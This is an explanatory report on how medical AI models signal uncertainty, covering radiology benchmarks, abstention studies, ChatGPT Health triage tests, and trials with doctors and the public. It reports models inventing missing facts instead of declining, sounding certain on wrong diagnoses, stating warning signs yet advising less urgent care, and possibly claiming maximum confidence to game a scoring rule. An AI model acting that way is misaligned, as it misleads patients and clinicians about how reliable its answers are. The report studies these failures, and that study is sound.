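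Equal gains and losses also affect how much confidence a model should report. Suppose that at a given confidence level, a right answer gains *s* points and a wrong answer loses *s* points. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score is *ps* − (1 − *p*)*s* = *s*(2*p* − 1).

As before, equal gains and losses put the threshold for answering at 50%. Above it, the expected score grows with the stake, so a model scores best on average by reporting the highest confidence available. At a 55% chance of being right, a stake of 10 earns 1 point on average and a stake of 5 earns half a point. If RadLE 2.0 matches gains and losses at every confidence level, as The Decoder's description suggests, it rewards a model for distinguishing chances above 50% from those below, but not for distinguishing 55% from 95%. The cyclist's clinic would need that second distinction because it wanted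 90% certainty before reassuring her.

The rule could also distort the comparison with radiologists. A radiologist who is 75% sure and honestly reports middling confidence, staking 5 points, would gain 2.5 points on average. One who is equally sure but claims maximum confidence would gain 5. If the radiologists used the scale honestly and some models always claimed the maximum, the gap between the radiologists and those models would look smaller than it is.

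Different penalties for wrong answers would reward honest reporting of each level of confidence. In the invented rule below, each step up in confidence adds one point to the gain for a correct answer but adds an increasing number of points to the loss for a wrong one.

| Confidence claimed | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | below 50% |
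| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% to 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 67% to 80% |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 80% to 90% |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | above 90% |

The thresholds come from comparing neighbouring levels. Moving from level 3 to level 4 gains one more point if the answer is right and loses nine more if it is wrong, so it raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. The Brier score also favours accurate confidence, but on a continuous scale, since a model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. The same is true of the logarithmic scoring rule that *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* describes as a training signal for models that write radiology reports.

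RadLE 2.0 is still a useful test, because its penalty for guessing separates models that would otherwise look alike. A high score is evidence that a model has good judgment about when to answer, but much weaker evidence that its stated confidence is accurate.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

The number of parameters (the adjustable values a model learns in training) is the simplest measure of scale, and four of the model families that Fazla and colleagues tested came in more than one size. The table compares the smallest and largest version in each family, using the method that worked best for each model, which makes all of them look better.

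| Family | Accuracy | Best AUROC | Lowest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 72B | 42.2% to 47.0% | 0.64 to 0.72 | 0.17 to 0.20 |
| LLaVA-v1.6, 7B to 34B | 35.5% to 39.0% | 0.62 to 0.67 | 0.21 to 0.19 |
| Molmo, 7B to 72B | 33.9% to 35.2% | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.15 to 0.11 |
| MedGemma, 4B to 27B | 37.2% to 39.3% | 0.58 to 0.56 | 0.44 to 0.19 |

Discrimination improved with size in three families and fell slightly in the fourth. Calibration improved in three and worsened in Qwen, the most accurate family. Accuracy gains were also small, so the table mainly shows that making these models up to ten times larger changed little about how they handled medical images.

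Kirichenko and colleagues studied a different skill, declining to answer questions that have no definite answer. They assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Some questions rest on a false premise, and others lack a necessary fact, as when a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The researchers used a smaller model to classify whether each reply declined to answer, and its classifications were correct for 88% of a sample that people had checked.

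The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined. On MediQ, the medical dataset in the collection, the models declined almost none of the questions they should have. The average share across datasets was almost the same for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Machcha and colleagues similarly found that size made little difference on the medical questions in MedAbstain.

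To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. The first model in each pair is a reasoning model built from the second, an ordinary model. The reasoning models declined to answer 24% less often on average. They did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects of their extra training, and they often invented the missing fact and then solved the problem.

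Letting s1.1 reason at greater length raised its accuracy, but it abstained just as often as before on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. The written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out, and a doctor or patient may read only the answer. These doubts also suggest that the models had some of the relevant information and did not use it, much as Hills found when he asked GPT-4o whether it could be wrong.

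Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards definite, correct answers. They found some support in Tülu, a series of models whose developers published a version after each stage of training. Abstention generally improved in the early stages and fell after the last one, which rewarded answers that a program could check. On questions with missing context, however, abstention fell sharply in the first stage. Patients ask such questions when they describe their symptoms incompletely.

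These results may not hold for current reasoning models. The two reasoning models in the direct comparison were open models adapted from existing ones, whereas companies build their leading products differently. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many more needless refusals. So the weakness is at least partly due to the models' default behavior, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt fixes the underlying problem.

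### Hard cases for the models of 2026

In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (October 2026) tested seven current systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 32 real patient cases through the interfaces that patients use. Most of the cases were orthopaedic, and nearly all included an X-ray or scan. The systems passed 47 of 224 attempts (21%). The best two systems each passed 8 of the 32 cases and the worst two each passed 5, a difference that chance could easily explain.

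Sharma and colleagues report that none of the 177 failed answers expressed doubt, asked for better images or declined. All seven systems failed on one published case, a 73-year-old woman with pain and swelling after a fall, three years after a knee replacement. Most diagnosed a fracture beside the implant, but some placed it in the thigh bone and others placed it in the shin bone on the same X-ray. Two recommended replacing the implant, which the graders considered unnecessary. DeepSeek's system came close to an exception in another case, where its failed answer stated that a CT scan had not been uploaded, although it had been.

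The test was small, and every case had to contain a feature that the experts expected to make a model fail, so the pass rate does not show how models would perform on ordinary patients. Anurag Sharma, the orthopaedic surgeon who led the clinical work, chose the cases, wrote the questions and graded all the answers before a panel of nineteen physicians reviewed the cases and grades. No physicians took the test for comparison, and each system had one graded attempt per case. The researchers may also charge AI developers for evaluation on the 28 cases they have kept private, which gives them an interest in a test on which models do badly.

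The absence of doubt is more informative than the pass rate, but it is also incomplete evidence. Sharma and colleagues did not ask the systems how confident they were or report how often the systems expressed doubt about cases they passed. If the systems never expressed doubt about those cases either, they simply sounded certain by default. A patient would then get no warning, but a direct question about confidence might still have produced one.

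Other results suggest that some warning was available. Six patients appeared twice, once in a multiple-choice question and once in an open one, and in 16 of 42 comparisons the same system passed one form and failed the other. ChatGPT had also given a different diagnosis for the woman's knee on an earlier date. Repeated runs would have revealed this instability, as they did in the ultrasound study by Han and colleagues, even though the wording of a single answer showed no sign of it.

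Asking a second company's model is a less reliable check. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. Sharma and colleagues read this as evidence of shared weaknesses, and two systems did both pass or both fail more often (74.4% of the time) than they would if their failures were independent (66.8%). But the researchers had taken several of the wrong options from systems' answers to the open questions, so models were already more likely to choose them. The systems would also fail together more often if some cases were harder than others.

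### What has changed with scale

Newer models get more medical images right. Where researchers have asked for confidence or measured agreement between runs, the best recent models also tend to separate their right answers from their wrong ones better, as the ultrasound cases and GPT-5.5's results on MetaMedQA suggest. To that extent, the view that self-assessment improves with accuracy is correct. But increasing model size alone has helped much less, and models have not reliably volunteered doubt more often as they have become more accurate.

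Developers' choices probably account for much of the difference. The Decoder reports that Meta nearly halved Muse Spark 1.1's rate of made-up answers because the model declined to answer more often. xAI's Grok 4.5 made up more answers than its predecessor because, although it had more knowledge, it was also more confident in its wrong answers. The Decoder does not tie either change to medical questions. Still, these stronger models came out at about the same time and their rates moved in opposite directions, which suggests that greater ability alone does not determine how often a model makes up answers.

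A model that gives poorer warnings can still do less harm. Suppose an older model diagnoses 50 of 100 patients correctly and flags half of its 50 errors, leaving 25 wrong diagnoses without a warning. A newer model diagnoses 80 correctly but flags only a quarter of its 20 errors, leaving 15. If nobody checks the diagnoses, patients are better off with the newer model. They are still better off with it if a doctor reviews only the flagged cases, but the doctor never sees three quarters of its errors, compared with half of the older model's. The doctor also has less reason to look for those errors after many correct answers in a row.

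## What models advise and what people do when a case is uncertain

A warning protects a patient only if someone acts on it. For the cyclist with the sore wrist, the chatbot has to recognize that a normal X-ray leaves the diagnosis in doubt, say so in its reply, and advise her to have the wrist examined again. She then has to follow that advice. If each of these four steps succeeded in 80% of such cases, independently of the others, all four would succeed in only 41%.

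Any of these steps can fail while the others work. A model can describe a danger in its explanation but ignore it in its advice, and a patient can overlook sound advice. Studies of calibration and discrimination assess only the doubt a model states. RadLE's handover index scores how well a model passes on uncertain cases, but it doesn't test what a clinician does next. Studies of triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, test the advice. Testing what people do with that advice requires trials with doctors or members of the public.

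### Emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within weeks, the company reported that about 40 million people a day were using it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, began testing its advice two days after the launch. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) examined whether ChatGPT Health told people to seek care as urgently as their condition required. At the time, the tool ran on a reasoning version of GPT-5 mini.

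The researchers wrote 30 cases in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, for 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance, and whether the patient mentioned a misleading opinion, such as a friend saying the symptoms were nothing serious. Three physicians independently set the correct level of urgency. For half of the vignettes they accepted only one level, and the table shows the results for those.

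| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the patient needed. It over-triaged 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home and triaged the other 35% correctly. The study's abstract gives the 35% figure in a sentence about dangerous failures, which makes it look like an error rate.

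All 64 emergency responses came from two cases. One patient had an asthma attack that repeated inhaler use had not controlled. The other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The asthma case accounted for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses, each of which advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

The tool's explanations often mentioned the danger. In one, it wrote that the asthma patient's carbon dioxide was slightly high, "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but added that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure. Other explanations cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues also reproduce responses that correctly identified early or mild ketoacidosis but did not send the patient to an emergency department. The prompt asked for the explanation first,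 so the tool wrote down the warning sign before it gave its recommendation. The reasoning models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested also left the uncertainty in their reasoning out of their final answers. A patient using Ramaswamy and colleagues' tool could read the warning, but would have had to go against the advice to benefit from it.

Laboratory results did not always improve the tool's advice. Without them, the tool sent the patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency department all 16 times. All five under-triaged responses came from the version that included results, and several described the patient's normal potassium or kidney function as reassuring. Five errors are too few to establish a pattern, but they show how a model can use extra data to give false reassurance.

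When patients could have stayed at home, the tool over-triaged them 95.3% of the time if it had only symptoms and history, and 34.4% of the time if it also had findings. In one case, a young man had a sore throat and a mild fever. With a negative test for streptococcal infection, the tool told him to stay at home all 16 times. Without the test, it sent him to a doctor 13 times, and some of those explanations cited the need to check for the infection. The study counts these as errors because the physicians assigned the same level to both versions. But Nazzal, in his balanced cases, counted it as correct for a model to respond to missing evidence, as it does when it recommends a test because the result is unknown. Some of the 65% over-triage rate may therefore reflect reasonable caution. Another 31 of the 83 over-triaged responses came from a single case, a young adult with rectal bleeding.

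When the physicians accepted two levels of urgency, the tool tended to choose the lower one. If both an emergency visit and an appointment within 24 to 48 hours were acceptable, it chose the appointment 72.7% of the time. A misleading opinion from a friend or relative also had more influence in these borderline cases. The recommendation changed in 13.3% of responses with such an opinion, compared with 3.3% without one. Most of the changed recommendations remained within the acceptable range.

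The prompt also asked for a confidence figure. In reply to a referee, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that confidence averaged 79.3% when the advice was correct and 76.1% when it was incorrect. The difference disappeared when they compared responses to the same vignette, so they concluded that confidence was uninformative. That comparison may be too strict, because it tests whether confidence varies correctly among 16 nearly identical versions of one case. A clinic would mainly want to know which cases are risky, and the confidence figures help a little with that. If the figures for correct and incorrect advice each followed a bell curve, the AUROC would be about 0.61, which is too low to rely on in an emergency.

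ChatGPT Health also has a safeguard outside the model's answer, a banner that links to a suicide crisis line. The researchers tested it on 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and it appeared for only four. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only symptoms and history, but in none when the prompt added normal blood test results, which were irrelevant to the danger. Safeguards built around a model can make up for its errors, but they need as much testing as the model does.

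### Whether the format caused the errors

Pulse, a magazine for British doctors, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed independent research but said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The spokesperson also said the company continuously updates the model.

The journal's referees had raised similar concerns before publication. One doubted that the prompts resembled real patients' messages and suggested letting the tool answer freely. The prompts told it to use only the information in the message, choose one of four letters and give an answer even if it would normally ask a question. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the fixed format made the answers comparable, and that real users would probably do worse because they give less complete information. The second argument is uncertain because a chatbot can ask a real user for missing information.

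The same referee objected that the emergencies covered only two medical conditions. The researchers had by then tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and the tool recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Including these lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Both rates depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often the tool misses emergencies in real use. The referee also noted that the 16 test conditions rarely changed the advice, so the 960 responses provide much less independent evidence than 960 unrelated responses would.

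In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection about format. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they used other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their first experiment included a new asthma case, which language models had drafted under a physician's direction. When they had to choose a lettered option, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care, the correct answer, in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended it every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in all 25 runs with either format.

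The second experiment used the 60 original vignettes and gave a different result. A language model rewrote them as messages from patients, keeping the medical facts, and a doctor checked the messages. Six models then answered each vignette twice in each of the formats below. Accuracy is the share of answers within the range that the original physicians accepted.

| Format | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
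|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's message, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's message, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |

With the original prompt, all eight under-triaged answers were about the asthma patient without test results. Each model answered that vignette twice, and 8 of the 12 answers were wrong. Several strong models therefore got this case wrong, not just ChatGPT Health.

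The scoring explains a large part of why under-triage looked much worse with free answers. Two other models sorted these answers into the four levels of urgency, and they put advice to see a doctor the same day in the category for 24 to 48 hours. Every free answer they counted as under-triage had given that advice. For an asthma patient, it may be close to an emergency visit if an appointment is available that afternoon, but at eleven at night it may mean waiting until morning.

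In 60% of the free answers, going to the emergency department also depended on something the patient had to check or report. Fraile Navarro and colleagues see this as normal behaviour for a chatbot that expects a reply, which a single-message test cannot score. It also makes the patient responsible for recognising the danger. "Go if your breathing gets worse" is good advice only for someone who can recognise the change and will act on it.

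These experiments partly support OpenAI. Changing the format can take a model from always failing a case to always getting it right, so 52% isn't a fixed rate for chatbots in general. But the six models were no more accurate on the original vignettes when they could answer freely, and the retest did not include ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest comparing their results with ChatGPT Health's answers to the basic version of each emergency vignette, which has no misleading opinion or obstacle to care. It under-triaged one of those four. That comparison makes the tool look more accurate than it was, because it answered one of the other three vignettes correctly only once in 16 attempts, and that attempt was the basic version.

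Doctors also disagree about urgency. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a physician review a deliberately difficult sample of answers. The physician's own choice fell within the original study's accepted range for only six of the 15 answers that needed a second look. Some apparent errors in triage studies may therefore be differences of medical opinion, though this is less likely for ketoacidosis, which Ramaswamy and colleagues classify as an emergency by definition.

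Newer models have done better on a different set of cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested answers to questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk answers from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. ChatGPT-5.5 recognised all the warning signs in 44 of its 50 answers and gave acceptable advice in 42. These two totals were also close for each of the other models. This suggests that much of the under-triage began with a missed warning sign, whereas ChatGPT Health recognised the asthma patient's warning signs but gave advice that ignored them. Because the cases differed, the results do not show that OpenAI has fixed the earlier problem.

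### Listing the possible diagnoses

A model can also express doubt by giving a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. The *JAMA Network Open* study of 21 models and 29 cases, discussed earlier, tested this skill. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model failed to produce an appropriate list more than 80% of the time, although the models usually reached the correct final diagnosis once they had all the information.

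The researchers began each case with the patient's age, sex and symptoms, then added examination findings and laboratory results. Medical students graded the answers at each stage. A model that failed to list the right possibilities still received the information for the next stage, so a correct final diagnosis does not show that it would have reached that diagnosis on its own. With a real patient, leaving a disease off the list could mean nobody orders the test for it.

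The seriousness of an 80% failure rate depends on the grading rule, which Mass General Brigham does not explain. Suppose a reference list contains six diagnoses and a model has an independent 75% chance of naming each one. If the graders required all six, the model would fail 82% of the time, but if they gave credit for each correct diagnosis, it would score 75% on average. A strict rule makes sense if the missing diagnosis is the dangerous one, but much less sense if it is a rare alternative that would not change which test comes next.

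The study combined possible diagnoses, tests, final diagnosis and treatment into one score, which did not include confidence. Grok 4 and GPT-5 scored highest, at 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, at 64%. A model may list few possible diagnoses because it is too confident in one or because it failed to generate the others, and the score does not distinguish between these causes. The results therefore show that models express the range of possibilities poorly at the start of a case, but not that they are overconfident.

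### Fewer missed patients through more caution

A model can also falsely reassure fewer patients by rating fewer people as low risk. Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) found this in patients who had bled around the brain from a burst aneurysm (*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*). In the following days, some suffer delayed cerebral ischaemia, in which part of the brain loses its blood supply.

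The researchers gave the records of 216 patients at a Turkish hospital to GPT-5.5 Thinking and two experienced intensive care specialists. Each predicted the complication three times per patient, using data from day 1, days 1 and 3, and days 1, 3 and 5. Of the 201 patients with a clear outcome, 60 had the complication. The model distinguished these 60 patients from the other 141 about as well as the specialists did, with AUROCs of 0.703 to 0.747 compared with 0.712 to 0.764.

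Of the 60 patients who had the complication, the model falsely reassured 7 in the first round, 3 in the second and 2 in the third, meaning it rated them as low risk. One specialist falsely reassured 7 to 9 patients per round and the other 10 to 14. But the model rated only 21.8% of all patients as low risk, compared with about 40% for the specialists. In each round, it gave a moderate or high rating to about 32 more of the 141 patients without the complication than a specialist did.

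Ay and colleagues therefore attribute the model's low rate of false reassurance to caution rather than better judgment. The specialists could have lowered their rate in the same way, by rating fewer patients as low risk. The model's caution could be the right policy, because a patient can lose part of the brain if doctors miss this complication, while an unnecessary rating of moderate risk may only mean closer monitoring. A hospital with few intensive care beds might decide otherwise.

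The model gave two percentages, the probability of the complication and its confidence in that estimate. The probability was somewhat informative, with a Brier score of 0.183 to 0.189, compared with 0.21 for a forecaster who gave every patient the average risk of about 30%. The confidence figure was much less useful because it averaged about 74% for correct predictions and 73% for incorrect ones. Predictions with a confidence of at least 75% were wrong less often than the rest, but about a quarter were still wrong.

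Asking the model the same question again would probably have exposed few of its errors. When the researchers ran 20 patients' cases through the model three times, it nearly always put each patient in the same risk category, and its probabilities differed by an average of only 3.9 points. Its confidence figure varied much more between runs than the probability did. A doctor who wanted a warning from this model would do better to check how close the probability was to the threshold for action than to rely on the model's confidence.

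### Why a disclaimer is not a confidence figure

By 2025, chatbots had almost stopped adding disclaimers to medical answers. Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* describes a study in which Roxana Daneshjou of Stanford and colleagues tested 18 commercial models from five companies. They submitted 500 medical questions from patients and 1,500 images, divided equally among mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs, three times each. Models from 2022 included disclaimers in 26.3% of their answers to the written questions, and models from 2025 did so in 0.97%. For images, the rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

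The researchers defined a disclaimer as an explicit statement that the model is not a licensed medical professional and that its answer should not replace professional advice. It describes the model rather than the patient. A disclaimer on every answer might be a fair general warning, but like the constant 60% of the invented model C, it could not help anyone decide which answers to check.

The definition also excludes warnings that are more useful. If a chatbot told the cyclist that an X-ray can miss a broken scaphoid and that she should have the wrist examined again, its reply would count as having no disclaimer. So the drop in disclaimers doesn't show that models have become less likely to express doubt about a particular case. The percentages also don't show whether the older models added disclaimers more often when they were wrong.

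The loss may still matter to people who do not know how unreliable a chatbot can be. Daneshjou and colleagues warn that users may overestimate the authority of its answers, and they recommend disclaimers that vary with how serious the question is and how much harm could result. Such a disclaimer would reflect how much harm a mistake could do, but patients also need to know how likely a mistake is. For that, the system would still need a signal of its own reliability.

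### How doctors respond to a model's suggestions

Doctors could in principle catch a model's errors before they reach the patient. A team led by Jiyoung Song at Seoul National University Hospital tested this in a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that ten readers assessed 100 chest cases with X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans and received suggested diagnoses and the reasons for them from a model.

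The researchers used one accurate system and one inaccurate one. GPT-5 received radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right in 27%. AuntMinnie attributes the higher accuracy to the written descriptions, but the models also differed, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

Better reasons made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (1.71). An odds ratio multiplies the odds of an event, so a reader who would otherwise accept 30% of wrong suggestions would accept about 42% with an odds ratio of 1.71. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (0.54, which would lower 30% to about 19%), as were readers with more confidence in their own judgment (0.80).

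In one case, the model wrongly suggested that a mass in a woman's chest wall was a synovial sarcoma. It described the mass on the CT scan in convincing detail, and the researchers rated its reasons 4 out of 5. Four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, the model correctly identified a fungal infection of the lung. Three of five readers had chosen a different diagnosis, but all five chose the correct one after reading the model's reasons. Both explanations were fluent, so the readers could not tell from fluency alone which to trust.

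This complicates the case for giving doctors a model's reasons. In the study by Strong and colleagues, twenty researchers interpreted spine reports more accurately when given reasons, but they saw them only after disagreeing with the model. In ordinary use, a doctor may read persuasive reasons before forming an opinion. A hospital could reduce this risk by asking for the doctor's diagnosis first, but the doctor could still switch to the model's, as three readers did in the fungal infection case.

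Song and colleagues found that readers handled suggestions better when the model's confidence was high (odds ratio 3.82), though the association was weaker among experts. This doesn't show that displaying the confidence figure improved their decisions. Models are often more confident about easier cases, in which the suggestion is more likely to be right and readers are more likely to recognise that it is. The same association could therefore arise even if nobody saw the figure. To test the effect of displaying it, researchers would have to show it to some readers and hide it from others on the same cases.

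Randomised trials have compared doctors who had a language model with doctors who did not. Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, review several of them:

- Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written diagnostic cases. The median score for reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial is compatible with a modest benefit or a small harm.
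- In a trial on treatment decisions, 92 physicians worked through five cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2), but they took about two minutes longer per case.

These trials tested the effect of access to a model, not the effect of seeing its confidence. An average score also doesn't show how doctors used the advice. A gain of 2 points could mean that the advice led doctors to correct two decisions in 100 and spoil none, or to correct twelve and spoil ten. Barone and colleagues therefore recommend counting harmful changes of decision separately. They also distinguish a model's calibration from a doctor's appropriate reliance on it, which means accepting good advice and rejecting bad. A well-calibrated confidence figure helps only if the doctor uses it to decide which advice to accept.

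There is no good evidence yet that showing doctors a language model's confidence improves their decisions. Ay and colleagues warn that it could encourage unwarranted trust, and they call for prospective studies of whether to show the confidence, hide it or add an explanation. GPT-5.5 Thinking's confidence averaged 74% for correct predictions and 73% for incorrect ones, so it is hard to see how a doctor could have benefited from seeing it.

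### How the public responds to a chatbot

People at home know less that would help them challenge a wrong answer, and they also have to decide what to tell the chatbot. In a randomised trial, researchers at Oxford gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of common medical situations, drawn from a set of ten. Some participants used one of three chatbots, while the others used their usual source, typically a search engine. Both groups then had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and say where they would seek care.

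Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, gives the results for the chatbots alone and for the people who used them:

| Who answered | Identified the condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full description | 95% | 56% |
| People using the chatbots | 34% | 44% |

Lin says that the people with chatbots did no better than the control group. But a doctor who worked on the trial writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that the chatbot group was less likely than the control group to identify the condition and no better at choosing where to seek care.

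The conversations show several reasons why the chatbots' knowledge did not reach users. Participants often left out information the chatbot needed, and small changes in wording could produce very different advice. The chatbots also misinterpreted important details. In many conversations, the chatbot mentioned the right condition, but the participant did not notice it or remember it when giving a final answer. Users could also miss or forget a sentence of doubt in the middle of a long reply.

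Poor communication explains more of the failure to identify the condition than of the failure to choose the right care. Correct identification fell by 61 points when people took part, from 95% to 34%, but correct choices of care fell by only 12, from 56% to 44%. Even with the full description, the chatbots recommended the wrong care 44% of the time, so clearer conversations would not have been enough.

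The trial comes closest to testing the whole chain, but it did not measure uncertainty or record what real patients did. Its participants described somebody else's symptoms from a card. A person in pain might describe the problem better because she can feel where it hurts, or worse because she is frightened. The chatbots have changed since the trial, although the doctor in Business Standard argues that tests of newer systems show similar problems. Lin concludes that chatbots must become much better at asking for information that patients do not know is relevant. The cyclist may not think to mention that it hurts when she presses the hollow at the base of her thumb, and her decision to return to hospital could depend on whether the chatbot asks.
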